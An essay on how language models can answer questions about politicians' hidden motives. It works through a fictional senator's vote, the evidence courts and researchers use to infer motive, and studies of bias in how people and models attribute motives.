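# How language models should answer requests to explain politicians' hidden motives

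## What does a request for a politician's hidden motive ask for?

Politicians give reasons for what they do, and much of politics involves other people doubting those reasons. Opponents say that a senator voted to please her donors, and columnists write that a minister resigned because a scandal was about to break. People now also ask about such motives when they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chatbot that explains why a politician "really" did something makes a claim about a living person's private motives, usually with only public documents as evidence. Users also ask chatbots whether a newspaper or television channel is left-wing or right-wing. The answer is a judgement about an organisation rather than a person, but it can also damage a reputation. One request easily leads to the other, because someone who reads an accusation against a senator may well want to know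 who is making it.

### Motive, and what people mistake for it

A motive is the reason that moved a person to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt British finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

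Her motive is to benefit the company. If she tells Parliament that she is worried about children's weight, that is her stated reason, the reason she gives in public. Her intent is what she means to do, which is to tax sugary drinks, and it would be the same even if she had a different motive. The effect is what the tax brings about, which may be healthier children or only higher prices for sugary drinks. Her incentive is what she stands to gain or lose from the tax, whether or not that influences her. Here, it is her household's share of the extra sales.

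An honest Chancellor with the same husband could bring in the same tax and make the same speech, and the company would profit just as much. The incentive, stated reason, intent and effect would all be the same, and only the motive would differ. Of these five, only the motive is usually missing from the public record.

Criminal courts use part of this distinction. A man who poisons his aunt to inherit her house intends to kill her, and his motive is to get the house. The prosecutor has to prove the intent but does not normally have to prove the motive, though doing so may help persuade a jury.

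Asking why a politician acted is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between what favours an action, what motivated the person and what explains the action, and these can differ. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the killing, but nothing about her conduct favours it, since she is innocent. Legislators also act on false beliefs, more often than their critics allow. Suppose a senator votes against a bill because she has misread it and thinks it will close a hospital in her state. A critic who proves that the hospital was never in danger has shown that she was wrong, but not that she was lying about her motive.

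People can also have several reasons at once. In the encyclopedia's example, someone may vacuum the house early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Or the person may know of both reasons and act on only one. The philosopher Donald Davidson built an influential argument on that second possibility. He argued that having a reason isn't enough to make it a person's motive, because she can know she has a reason to do something and do it without acting on that reason. Something must connect the reason to the act, and Davidson held that the connection is causal. The same argument distinguishes a politician's incentives from her motives. A senator can know that a vote will please her donors and still cast it for another reason.

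### Senator Vale votes no

In a fictional case, Senator Vale votes against a drug-price bill. Vale has taken $400,000 from drug makers, represents a state with 12,000 pharmaceutical jobs, and opposed price controls for years before the first donation. A user asks a chatbot, "What's the real reason Vale voted no?"

The donations are an incentive, and so are the jobs, because a senator who frightens 12,000 workers and their families may lose votes. The years of opposition are earlier conduct, from which one might infer a conviction. Vale's intent seems clear, because a senator who votes no normally means to stop the bill, although legislators sometimes vote no in the hope of getting a better one. The effect depends on the count. If the bill failed by thirty votes, Vale's vote did not change any prices. None of these facts is the motive itself, and how well they support an inference about it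 is a question of evidence.

The user's wording adds two assumptions that aren't among the facts. "Real" suggests that whatever Vale said in public was a pretext, and "the reason" suggests that there was only one. Vale may have weighed the jobs and the principle together and barely thought about the money, or thought mostly about the money and barely about the other two.

### Six ways of asking

Users can ask about Vale in quite different forms, and the evidence that a sound answer needs changes with the form.

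An open question, such as "Why did Vale vote no?", assumes only that Vale voted no. Some people who ask it may want only the stated reason, which a floor speech or press release will supply. Anyone who wants the motive also needs the voting history, the timing of the donations, what Vale said to different audiences, and what comparable senators did. An open question also allows the answer that the record does not establish why Vale voted no.

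"Why is Vale selling out?" is a loaded question because it takes for granted the disputed claim that Vale gave up a principle for gain. Almost any direct answer accepts that claim, whether it is "to keep the donors happy" or "to protect jobs at home". The first thing to establish is whether the evidence supports the claim. To sell out is to abandon a position, so somebody would have to show that Vale once held a different one, or at least that Vale traded the vote for something. The long opposition to price controls is therefore relevant in a way that it would not be if the user had only asked whether the vote was wise.

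Then there is the demand for one word: "Money or principle? One word." The form looks modest and is in fact the most exacting, because a single word has no room for a second motive or for any statement of how sure the speaker is. "Money" asserts that the donations moved Vale and, by its silence, that the jobs and the convictions did not. To justify it one would need evidence that rules out the rivals, and not just evidence that makes money a plausible candidate. ("Unclear" is also one word.)

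Some users ask whether Vale is a narcissist or a sociopath and expect the diagnosis to explain the vote. The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater Rule, adopted in 1973, forbids the association's members to give a professional opinion on a public figure's mental health unless they have examined the person and have authorization to speak. The rule was a response to a survey that the magazine *FACT* published before the 1964 US presidential election, in which 1,189 psychiatrists called the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, psychologically unfit for the office. Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* recounts that some of them added a narrative to justify the opinion, though they had never examined him. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* gives the grounds for the rule: an evaluation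 requires consent, the established method requires a first-hand examination and careful study of the medical history, and remarks from a distance can stigmatize people who have a mental illness.

Not all psychiatrists accept this. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*, a critique from within the field, points out that expert witnesses, insurers and writers of psychological biographies all reach diagnoses without an interview, and concludes that the rule was an excessive response to an embarrassing episode. The objection has some force against a ban on speaking, but it helps the user who asks about Vale less. An expert witness who has not met the patient will usually have a medical file to read, whereas the user has a roll-call vote and a list of donations. The rule does not bind chatbots or journalists, but its account of what a diagnosis rests on still applies to them. Even a correct diagnosis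 would not explain why Vale opposed this particular bill, since narcissists vote on both sides.

Some users want the case for one side rather than an overall judgment of what is true. A debating coach or a campaign, for example, might ask a model to "write the strongest case that Vale voted for the drug makers." The model may leave out the other side's best points, but it may not invent facts, and it must report the facts it uses accurately, so $400,000 can't become $4 million. What the user wants argued also matters. An argument against Vale's position on drug prices needs evidence about drug prices, whereas an argument that Vale is corrupt accuses a named person. If someone removes the label "one-sided argument" and passes the text along, readers will see only the accusation.

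The last kind of request is to label a news outlet, as in "Is the paper that reported the donations left or right?" Answering it need not involve anyone's motive. The user wants the outlet's lean, meaning its place on a left-right scale. Evidence of lean comes from comparing a large body of the outlet's work, or its audience, with those of other outlets using the same measure. One hostile article about Vale would not be enough. Often the user is probably trying to find out whether to believe the article, which depends on the outlet's reliability, meaning how accurate and well sourced its reporting is. A paper can lean strongly left or right and still report the donation figures correctly.

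### Who is asking

Only a minority of Americans take political questions to a chatbot, but that is still many people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults. AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, conducted it in late September 2026, some weeks before the midterm elections. Of these adults, 21% had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

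*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, gives a lower figure from mid-October: 8% of the 5,273 adults surveyed were using chatbots for information about the elections. The two results are compatible because AP-NORC asked about AI in general and included people who only planned to use it, while Pew counted people who said they were using a chatbot at the time. Even the lower figure represents about 20 million adults.

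Those people mostly want information about the candidates themselves. A local news report on the Pew survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), lists their purposes: 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard or read about candidates or issues, 65% looked into candidates' lives and careers, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose. The list has no entry for motives, but some questions about motives presumably fall under checking claims. For example, a user might hear that Vale is in the pocket of the drug industry and ask a chatbot whether that is true.

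The habit is likely to spread as more people use chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter of US adults use them every day. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% were not comfortable with a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate. But the people who are reluctant to use chatbots this way are not the ones who will read the answer about Vale. According to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the groups of voters who are more likely to consult AI are also more likely to trust it.

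### Where the answer comes from

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns from a vast quantity of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. Further training steers it toward replies that people find useful. This process doesn't guarantee that a sentence is true, and models can state falsehoods fluently because a false sentence can fit the patterns of good prose as well as a true one. With web search, the software also fetches current pages on the subject and adds their text to the model's input, so the model can use and cite them.

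Search helps, though not uniformly. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots mostly pushed back against falsehoods spread by foreign states and did better than traditional search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than those results. Factual errors are also common. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that the company Forum AI had asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections.

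Readers have trouble spotting such errors. One voter who had researched candidates with AI told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "It felt easier, but I am not sure that everything was correct." That voter could at least have checked a candidate's position on the candidate's website, and Forum AI could compare the chatbots' answers with recorded facts. There is no such record of Vale's motive, so any answer to the user's question has to be an inference from the vote, the money, the jobs and the years of opposition.

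## What evidence can show why a politician acted?

A fact is evidence of a politician's motive only to the extent that it would be less likely if the politician had acted for some other reason. Drug makers also give money to senators who sincerely oppose price controls. If most of those senators receive it, Vale's $400,000 from drug makers does little to show whether Vale acted for the money or out of conviction. Some kinds of evidence distinguish between motives much better than others.

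### Ranking the evidence

Private records and sworn testimony are usually the strongest evidence. Senators write to their staff to get things done, so they have less reason to disguise their motives there than in a press release. A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying. But a memo can still mislead. A fundraiser who wants credit or another donation might write that a donation secured a senator's vote, and he may know nothing about the senator's reasons.

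What a politician tells different audiences can also be evidence of motive. Suppose Vale tells a town hall that price controls would delay new medicines, and tells a dinner of drug executives that they have a friend in the Senate. The two statements are compatible, and politicians properly stress different reasons to different people. There is stronger evidence that Vale doesn't believe the public reason if Vale privately calls the argument about new medicines nonsense. If Vale has given the same reason to people who disliked hearing it, that counts in Vale's favour.

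A politician's departure from past conduct or normal procedure needs an explanation, and a hidden motive is one possibility. If Vale had backed price controls for ten years and then voted against them, something must have changed. It might have been the donations, but it might also have been a new study or a new factory in the state.

Timing alone is weaker evidence. Campaigns raise money all year, so a politician will nearly always have received some donation shortly before a vote. Timing matters most when it coincides with a change of position, because an innocent explanation then has to account for both the change and its date.

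An incentive alone is the weakest kind of evidence. Almost every vote in a legislature benefits a past or potential donor, so one can find an incentive for nearly any vote, including a sincere one. An incentive is therefore not much evidence of motive, though it is a good reason to look for more.

This order is only a rule of thumb. A vague memo from a junior aide is worth less than a well-documented reversal.

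### How courts infer purpose

American courts have long had to infer officials' motives, because some official acts are unlawful only if done for a forbidden reason. A leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 racially integrated townhouses for low- and moderate-income people in a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were black. The site was zoned only for single-family houses, and the village board voted six to one against rezoning it. The developer sued for racial discrimination.

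The Court held that an unequal effect on black people was not enough. The developer had to prove that a discriminatory purpose was one of the factors that moved the board. (The justices wrote "intent" and "purpose", but they were asking about motive, since nobody doubted that the board meant to refuse.) Justice Lewis Powell's opinion set out where to look for proof, without claiming that the list was complete, and then applied it to the village:

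- **Effect.** Minorities made up 18% of the Chicago area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing. The refusal arguably fell more heavily on them, which Powell treated as a starting point.
- **Historical background.** The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, when it adopted its first zoning map.
- **Sequence of events.** Nothing sudden had happened. Powell wrote that it would have been "a far different case" if the village had always allowed apartments there and had changed the rule on hearing of the plan.
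- **Departures from normal procedure.** The request went through the usual steps, with two extra hearings partly for the developer's benefit. Nobody asked the village's own planner for an opinion, which the Court found curious, but the developer had not shown what part the planner usually played.
- **Departures from the usual standards.** The village allowed apartments mainly as a buffer between houses and commercial districts. It had adopted that policy long before the developer arrived and had applied it fairly consistently.
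- **Statements at the time.** The official minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning, and nothing in one board member's testimony at trial suggested a racial motive.

The developer lost. Powell contrasted the case with an earlier one from the city of Lawton, which had refused to rezone a former school site for low-income housing. All the land around that site already had the high-density zoning the builders wanted, and both the current and the former planning director testified that there was no zoning reason to refuse. The courts found a racial motive in Lawton, but in Arlington Heights an innocent explanation fitted nearly everything the board had done.

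The trial judge acknowledged that some residents who spoke against the townhouses may well have objected to black neighbours, but he found that the evidence did not show that this had motivated the board. Likewise, proof that drug makers gave money to Vale in order to kill the bill would establish the drug makers' motive, but not the senator's.

In 2019 the Court decided a case with much better records. The Trump administration wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross had taken steps to bring back the question a week into the job, with no concern for voting rights. His staff then tried to get other agencies to request the data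 before they turned to the voting-rights explanation. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) reported that Chief Justice John Roberts called the stated reason "contrived" in a part of the opinion that the Court's liberals supported.

The Court concluded only that the stated reason did not adequately explain the decision. It did not say what did. Roberts also accepted, in a passage that the magazine Reason quotes, that in a typical case an agency may have both stated and unstated reasons. This case was unusual because the only stated reason seemed to be invented. Likewise, a critic who proves that Vale's stated reason is a pretext has ruled out only one explanation. The donors or the jobs could still explain what Vale did, as could something nobody has thought of.

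Justice Samuel Alito objected that judges had no authority to decide whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", as quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. His objection concerns the powers of judges, so it gives voters and journalists no reason to stop asking about motives. But even judges who do inquire into motives are cautious. Powell warned that such inquiries intrude on the other branches of government, and the trial judge in Arlington Heights did not let the developer's lawyers question board members about their motives at the time of the vote.

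### What politicians want

Without private records, people tend to rely on a general theory of what politicians want. Political scientists have developed several such theories. Mayhew (2012), in *Congress*, reprinted from part of a 1974 book, treats members of Congress as "single-minded seekers of reelection" and argues that this goal explains much of what they do. They advertise themselves, claim credit for benefits and take positions that their voters like. A vote can show voters where a member stands even if it doesn't change the result, so the theory can explain Vale's vote whether the bill failed by one vote or thirty.

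In a 1973 book on House committees, Richard Fenno found that members had three goals: re-election, influence within the House and good public policy. Members weighed these differently, and those who cared most about re-election sought seats on committees that could help their constituents. In a university lecture, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik (2020) lists professional advancement and a majority for one's party alongside re-election and policy.

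Theories like these describe members in general, and Mayhew's is deliberately simplified. They help an observer think of possible motives, but are much less useful for choosing between those motives in a particular case. For example, the desire for re-election fits both cynical explanations of Vale's vote, because donations pay for campaigns and the 12,000 pharmaceutical workers can vote.

A further difficulty is that a state with many pharmaceutical workers will tend to elect senators who already oppose price controls. A sincere vote against those controls can therefore look exactly like one cast only to win the next election.

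### Donations and votes

Donors also choose which politicians to fund, so the link between money and votes is hard to interpret. Ferguson et al. examined votes on the GENIUS Act, a US law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. They found that each additional $1,000 from cryptocurrency interests was associated with a 0.2% increase in the odds that a legislator voted yes. The odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. Over $100,000, the increase compounds to about 22%.

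A correlation between donations and votes can arise in at least three ways. The money may change votes, a record of friendly votes may attract money, or something else, such as ideology or local industry, may produce both. Kalla and Broockman point out in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that money could also change votes without producing a positive correlation. If donors ignore their safe allies and spend on undecided politicians, the figures could show no relationship, or even a negative one. These difficulties may help explain why the research is inconsistent. Kalla and Broockman cite a survey of the literature in which more than 75% of the studies were inconclusive or reached the opposite conclusion.

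One way to study the link between donations and votes is to test which comes first. Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020) did this for members of the US Congress from 1990 to 2018 in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*. They matched donations from oil and gas companies with members' scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that grades votes from 0 to 100. For each of 14 pairs of consecutive elections, they tested whether earlier votes predicted later donations and whether earlier donations predicted later votes, while allowing for each member's earlier level of both.

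Votes predicted later donations in 13 of the 14 pairs. On average, a member whose score was ten points lower received $1,700 more at the next election. Donations predicted later votes in only two pairs, and weakly. In the stronger of those, $10,000 received in 2004 was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the share of votes cast against environmental policies in 2006. The average association across all 14 pairs was about a tenth as large.

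This is good evidence that the companies reward legislators who vote their way, but weaker evidence that the money has no influence. Many members already vote against environmental policies nearly every time, so a donation could hardly make them do so more often. The study also covers only members who stayed in office from one election to the next, so it misses any effect money has on who gets elected. And a legislator who knows that the industry rewards friendly votes may cast one to get the reward, in which case the money would be the motive even though it came after the vote.

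Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024), in *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, got around the problem that donors choose whom to support by studying what happened to House candidates when one of the 1,000 largest donors in each election cycle died. There were 278 such deaths during the elections of 2008 to 2018, and their timing was presumably unrelated to the candidates' prospects or opinions. Each death cut a candidate's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. Candidates who won anyway voted more closely with their parties, by about 12% of a standard deviation, and introduced bills on a narrower range of subjects.

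Large donors appear to affect what legislators do, though the average effects on behaviour are modest. Battaglini and colleagues also report that about half of the legislators had sponsored a bill on a subject relevant to the donor's company while the donor was alive, and that 75% of those sponsored none in the next cycle. Legislators drop subjects for many reasons, so this figure needs a comparison with legislators whose donors lived. The effects did not depend on how much the dead donor had given directly. Prominent donors bring in other donors and contacts, so the sum on the public record can be a poor guide to a donor's importance. The industry's influence on Vale might be larger or smaller than the $400,000 suggests.

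Kalla and Broockman ran an experiment on access to politicians. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The people who wanted to attend were local members of the group who had all given to political campaigns, but the researchers chose at random which offices would be told this. Senior officials made themselves available between three and four times as often when their office knew that the visitors were donors. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that this information caused the difference. But the experiment did not test whether anyone changed a position or vote afterwards.

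The evidence about what donors want is clearer. Teso (2025), in *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior*, followed the donations of 401,557 corporate leaders between 1999 and 2018. When a member of Congress joined a committee that dealt with matters relevant to a leader's company, donations from that leader rose by 11%. Many corporate donors evidently hope to buy influence, but this finding doesn't show whether a given politician gave them any in return.

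Vale opposed price controls for years before the first donation, which fits the pattern Goldberg and colleagues found, in which donations follow a friendly record. This does not rule out that the money influenced Vale, because donations can also keep a politician from changing position. If voters had come to favour price controls and colleagues were changing their minds, the money might have stopped Vale from doing the same, and the voting record would look no different.

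### When there are several motives

The donors, the jobs and the convictions may all have influenced Vale, although they have so far appeared as competing explanations. Powell wrote in Arlington Heights that legislatures and administrative bodies rarely decide anything for a single reason, or even for one that an observer could call dominant.

The Court therefore asked two questions. The developer had to show that race was a motivating factor in the village's refusal. If it had succeeded, the village could still have defended the refusal by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. In Vale's case, the first question is whether the donations influenced the vote at all, and the second is whether they were decisive, meaning that Vale would not have voted yes without them.

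A reason can influence a politician's vote without being decisive. Suppose that the jobs, the donations and the convictions all moved Vale, and that any one of them would have been enough. Vale would still have voted no if any one had been absent, so none was decisive, although together they produced the vote. Now suppose that party leaders were pressing Vale hard to vote yes, and that it took all three to resist them. Removing any one would have changed the vote, so each was decisive. Neither case has a single "real" reason to discover, even with complete access to Vale's thoughts.

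The donations and sincere conviction could both have influenced Vale, so proof of one motive would not rule out the other. Partisans on both sides have an interest in treating the two as incompatible.

### When a false reason is a lie

Saying that Vale's "real" reason was money usually implies that the stated reason was a lie. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false and intends to deceive, so some newsrooms use the word only when they have evidence of that intent. In January 2017 Gerard Baker, then editor of The Wall Street Journal, said he would be careful with "lie" because it implies a deliberate intent to mislead. The same month the NPR reporter Mary Louise Kelly explained on air that she could compare Donald Trump's statements with the facts but could not see into his head to learn his intent.

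This caution can go too far. People do lie, and although nobody can directly observe another person's thoughts, intent to deceive leaves evidence, as other states of mind do. A politician has probably lied if they repeat a claim after an aide has shown them in writing that it is false, or if they tell the public one thing and a colleague the opposite on the same day.

In Vale's case, the evidence would have to show that Vale did not believe the stated reason or did not act on it. An economist's proof that price controls don't delay new medicines would show only that Vale was wrong, like the senator who misread a bill and feared for a hospital. A senator who mentions the medicines but not the donors may be giving a true but incomplete explanation.

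### The Vale case in numbers

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to combine these considerations. It works most simply with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, because 0.20 divided by 0.80 is 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which expresses the test for evidence at the start of this section as a number. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless for this question, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence matters.

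One hypothesis is that the donations were decisive, meaning that Vale's position on drug prices depended on them. All the figures below are invented, including the prior (starting probability) of 20%. The memo, a document from Vale's office that ties the vote to a donation, is also invented.

| Evidence, added in order | Probability if donations were decisive | Probability if they were not | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability that donations were decisive |
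|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (the prior) | – | – | – | 20% |
| Vale voted no | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | about 23% |
| Vale's opposition predates the donations | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | about 10% |
| A memo ties the vote to a donation | 0.20 | 0.005 | 40 | about 82% |

The vote is weak evidence, because a senator who depended on drug makers' money would almost certainly vote no, but so would most senators with Vale's state and opinions. Vale's long opposition is stronger evidence, and it counts against the hypothesis, because a senator whose position depended on the money would be less likely to have held it for years without receiving any. The memo supports the hypothesis and outweighs both. Such memos are rare even when donations are decisive, because people usually avoid putting such things in writing, but they are forty times rarer when donations are not decisive.

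On the same figures, if investigators search thoroughly for a memo and find none, the probability falls from 10% to about 8%. The drop is small because most guilty offices would have no memo either. If nobody has searched, the lack of a memo should not change the probability.

These percentages depend on several choices, most obviously the prior. Someone who thinks money decides half of all such votes starts at 50% and reaches about 31% after the first two pieces of evidence, then about 95% after the memo. Someone who starts at 5% reaches about 2%, then 48%. They disagree about Vale even though they agree on every fact and on the strength of every piece of evidence. Research can't settle their disagreement, because studies of donations estimate average effects on behaviour and don't count the votes that money decided. The prior should already reflect the $400,000 Vale took, so adding the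 donations later as new evidence would count them twice.

The likelihoods are also guesses, and the result depends heavily on the smallest one, 0.005, which is the probability that an office where donations are not decisive would produce such a memo. If boastful fundraisers write such memos more often, and the probability is 0.02, the final answer falls from 82% to about 53%. What the document says, who wrote it and what the writer could have known therefore deserve more attention than the arithmetic.

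Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. The first two pieces overlap a little, since a senator who has opposed price controls for years will probably vote no whatever the donors do. This overlap changes the result only slightly because the vote had so little weight. The error would be serious if someone counted the memo and then counted five newspaper articles about it as five more pieces of evidence.

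Finally, the calculation covers only whether the donations were decisive. If they were not, Vale may never have thought about the money, or may have thought about it a good deal but would have voted no regardless. A 10% chance that the donations were decisive is therefore compatible with a much higher chance that they played some part.

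## How do people and language models misjudge motives?

People's prior beliefs about a case like Vale's often depend on which side they are on. Supporters and opponents of Vale's party probably start with very different beliefs, and psychologists have measured a difference of this kind.

### Love on one side, hatred on the other

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans what motivates a party when it clashes with its rival. They randomly assigned each person to rate either their own party or the opposing one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the party acted from empathy, compassion and kindness toward its own people ("love") and from dislike, indifference and hatred toward the other side ("hate"). On average, they gave their own party 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hate,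 and the opposing party 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate. Waytz and his co-authors call this pattern the motive attribution asymmetry.

They found the same pattern in a violent conflict, using a four-point scale. A sample of 497 Israelis attributed Israeli support for bombing Gaza more to love of Israel (3.10) than to hatred of Palestinians (2.30), and Palestinian support for rocket fire more to hatred (3.27) than to love (2.23). The 1,266 Palestinians in a matching survey also thought that hatred motivated Israelis more than love did. But they attributed nearly as much hatred (3.29) as love (3.34) to their own side, so the tendency to see one's own side as motivated more by love than by hatred was weak among them.

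These ratings do not show who is wrong. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency, not an error. When Democrats and Republicans give opposite accounts of the same party, at least one account must be mistaken, but it could be the flattering account that the party's own members give.

The last of the five studies offered some of its 331 Democratic and Republican participants money for describing the opposing party's motives accurately. Participants without the offer rated the opposing party higher on hate (5.27) than on love (3.89), while those with the offer rated it higher on love (4.70) than on hate (4.35). Perhaps people can take a fairer view of their opponents when they have a reason to try. But nobody has a record of a party's true motives, so some participants may have guessed that the researchers would pay for the kinder answer.

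In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) describe their work as the first replication of this bias. They found a large asymmetry among 635 American partisans in 2018, among another 641 in 2019, and again three months later among the 500 from the second group who remained in the study. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but they did not judge their own party's motives differently from people who felt less threatened. The researchers measured how threatened people felt but did not manipulate it, so feeling threatened may be a cause or a result of the suspicion.

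*People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that liberals and conservatives both rated the other side as more unintelligent than immoral, and the result held in a representative sample. This is compatible with the findings of Waytz and his co-authors, who never offered stupidity as an answer. An opponent of Vale might believe that the senator fell for the industry's arguments, which requires no bad motive.

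People who say that a political opponent acted from spite are sometimes right. In Weisel and Böhm's *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, football fans and party supporters played games in which they could spend money to help their own group or to hurt a rival one. Hostility was an important motive in some games, depending on how bitter the rivalry was and whether the groups disagreed about morality.

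### Character and circumstance

People also tend to overestimate how much character explains what others do and underestimate how much circumstances explain it. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) takes its definition from the psychologist Lee Ross. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, people read essays for and against Fidel Castro. Even readers who knew that the writers had not chosen their side tended to think that people who had written pro-Castro essays sympathised with him.

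Senators are sometimes in the position of those writers, because party leaders and employers at home press them to vote a certain way. Someone who knows only that Vale voted no may conclude that Vale is greedy (or brave, if they dislike price controls) without considering how any senator from a state with 12,000 pharmaceutical jobs would have voted.

Psychologists dispute how general such errors are. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies, Bertram Malle tested the related claim that people explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. He found that the average difference was close to zero, but that there was a difference for negative events. Questions about a politician's hidden motives usually concern acts the questioner dislikes.

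False beliefs about the other party make partisans' misjudgments worse. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of the research, Democrats and Republicans overestimate how many people in the other party hold anti-democratic attitudes or would use violence for political ends. They then infer bad character from these exaggerated beliefs. Better information could correct such beliefs, but facts about Vale's state won't help an observer who never thinks to ask about it.

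Language models also differ in how they explain what people do. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) tested three models on scenarios about success and failure at school, at work and elsewhere. The larger ones leaned toward internal explanations, such as effort and ability, and the smallest leaned toward external ones, such as luck and the difficulty of the task. Three models are too few to show that size made the difference. An internal explanation can be a compliment, such as crediting someone's success to hard work.

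### Why a bad motive does not refute an argument

Suppose the cynics are right and Vale voted no to keep the donors happy. Vale also said that price controls would delay new medicines. The truth of that claim depends on how drug companies decide what to develop, which the donations to Vale don't affect. A critic who rejects the claim because of Vale's motive commits a fallacy that logicians call the circumstantial ad hominem. The writer C. S. Lewis mocked a version of it as "Bulverism", the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he became so foolish.

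A self-serving motive does not make a claim false. Supporters of price controls have interests too, and a senator who votes yes may want the support of insurers or elderly voters. Vale gains from saying that price controls would delay new medicines, and Vale's opponent gains from saying that they would not. If a self-serving motive made a claim false, both claims would be false, which is impossible because they contradict each other and one must be true.

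Motives do matter when listeners have to take someone's word. If Vale cites a confidential industry forecast, listeners can reasonably ask whether Vale would say the same thing if the forecast were different. If a senator would make a claim whether or not it was true, hearing it gives listeners no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they should be no more doubtful of the claim than they were before the senator spoke, and no more confident in it. A published study is equally strong evidence whether or not Vale is the one citing it, but a speaker with a stake in the issue may have left out unfavourable studies, so it is worth looking for them.

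Evidence of a politician's motive can refute a claim about that motive. If Vale says "I thought only of patients", proof that the donations decided the vote would show that the claim is false. But a user who asks why Vale "really" voted no may also want to know whether the bill was any good, and Vale's motive doesn't settle that.

### How models judged a whistleblower

People tend to be biased against their opponents when they judge motives. Recent tests suggest that language models tend to interpret motives charitably, at least when they judge a stranger in a story.

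*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story from earlier research on whistleblowers. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, to a regulator or to a national newspaper. Two samples, of 125 and 742 people, had rated Bauer's character and possible motives on a six-point scale. The motives were duty, concern for others, self-interest and the wish to harm or embarrass the colleague.

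Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. They told each model to answer as a person of a certain age, gender and student status, and collected 200 answers for each version of the story. The models' answers largely matched people's on which choices reflected well on Bauer's character, but differed on why he made them. On average, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points and duty 0.70 points higher than people did, and hostility 1.07 points and self-interest 0.91 points lower.

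People and models differed most clearly in how their ratings of Bauer changed if he reported the fraud. Wu and Dreher compared the models with the smaller human sample here. People thought Bauer was much more dutiful if he reported the fraud than if he stayed silent, but no keener to help others (a change of −0.01 points) and more hostile (+0.66). Every model rated him keener to help others if he reported it, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The models' hostility ratings either rose by less than people's or fell.

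The human ratings measure how people judge motives, and those judgments may be wrong. The story never reveals why Bauer acted. If people suspect whistleblowers too readily, the models may be closer to the truth. The researchers used a single story and did not register their analyses in advance, so the exact figures deserve less trust than the direction of the difference.

### Reading a motive inside a model

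A model might rate hostility low because its internal processing contains little sign of a hostile motive. Or the processing might contain a strong sign that does not reach the answer, perhaps because training has discouraged the model from accusing people who report fraud. Wu and Shi (2026) tried to find out which explanation is right in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They used Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, because they could inspect its internal workings.

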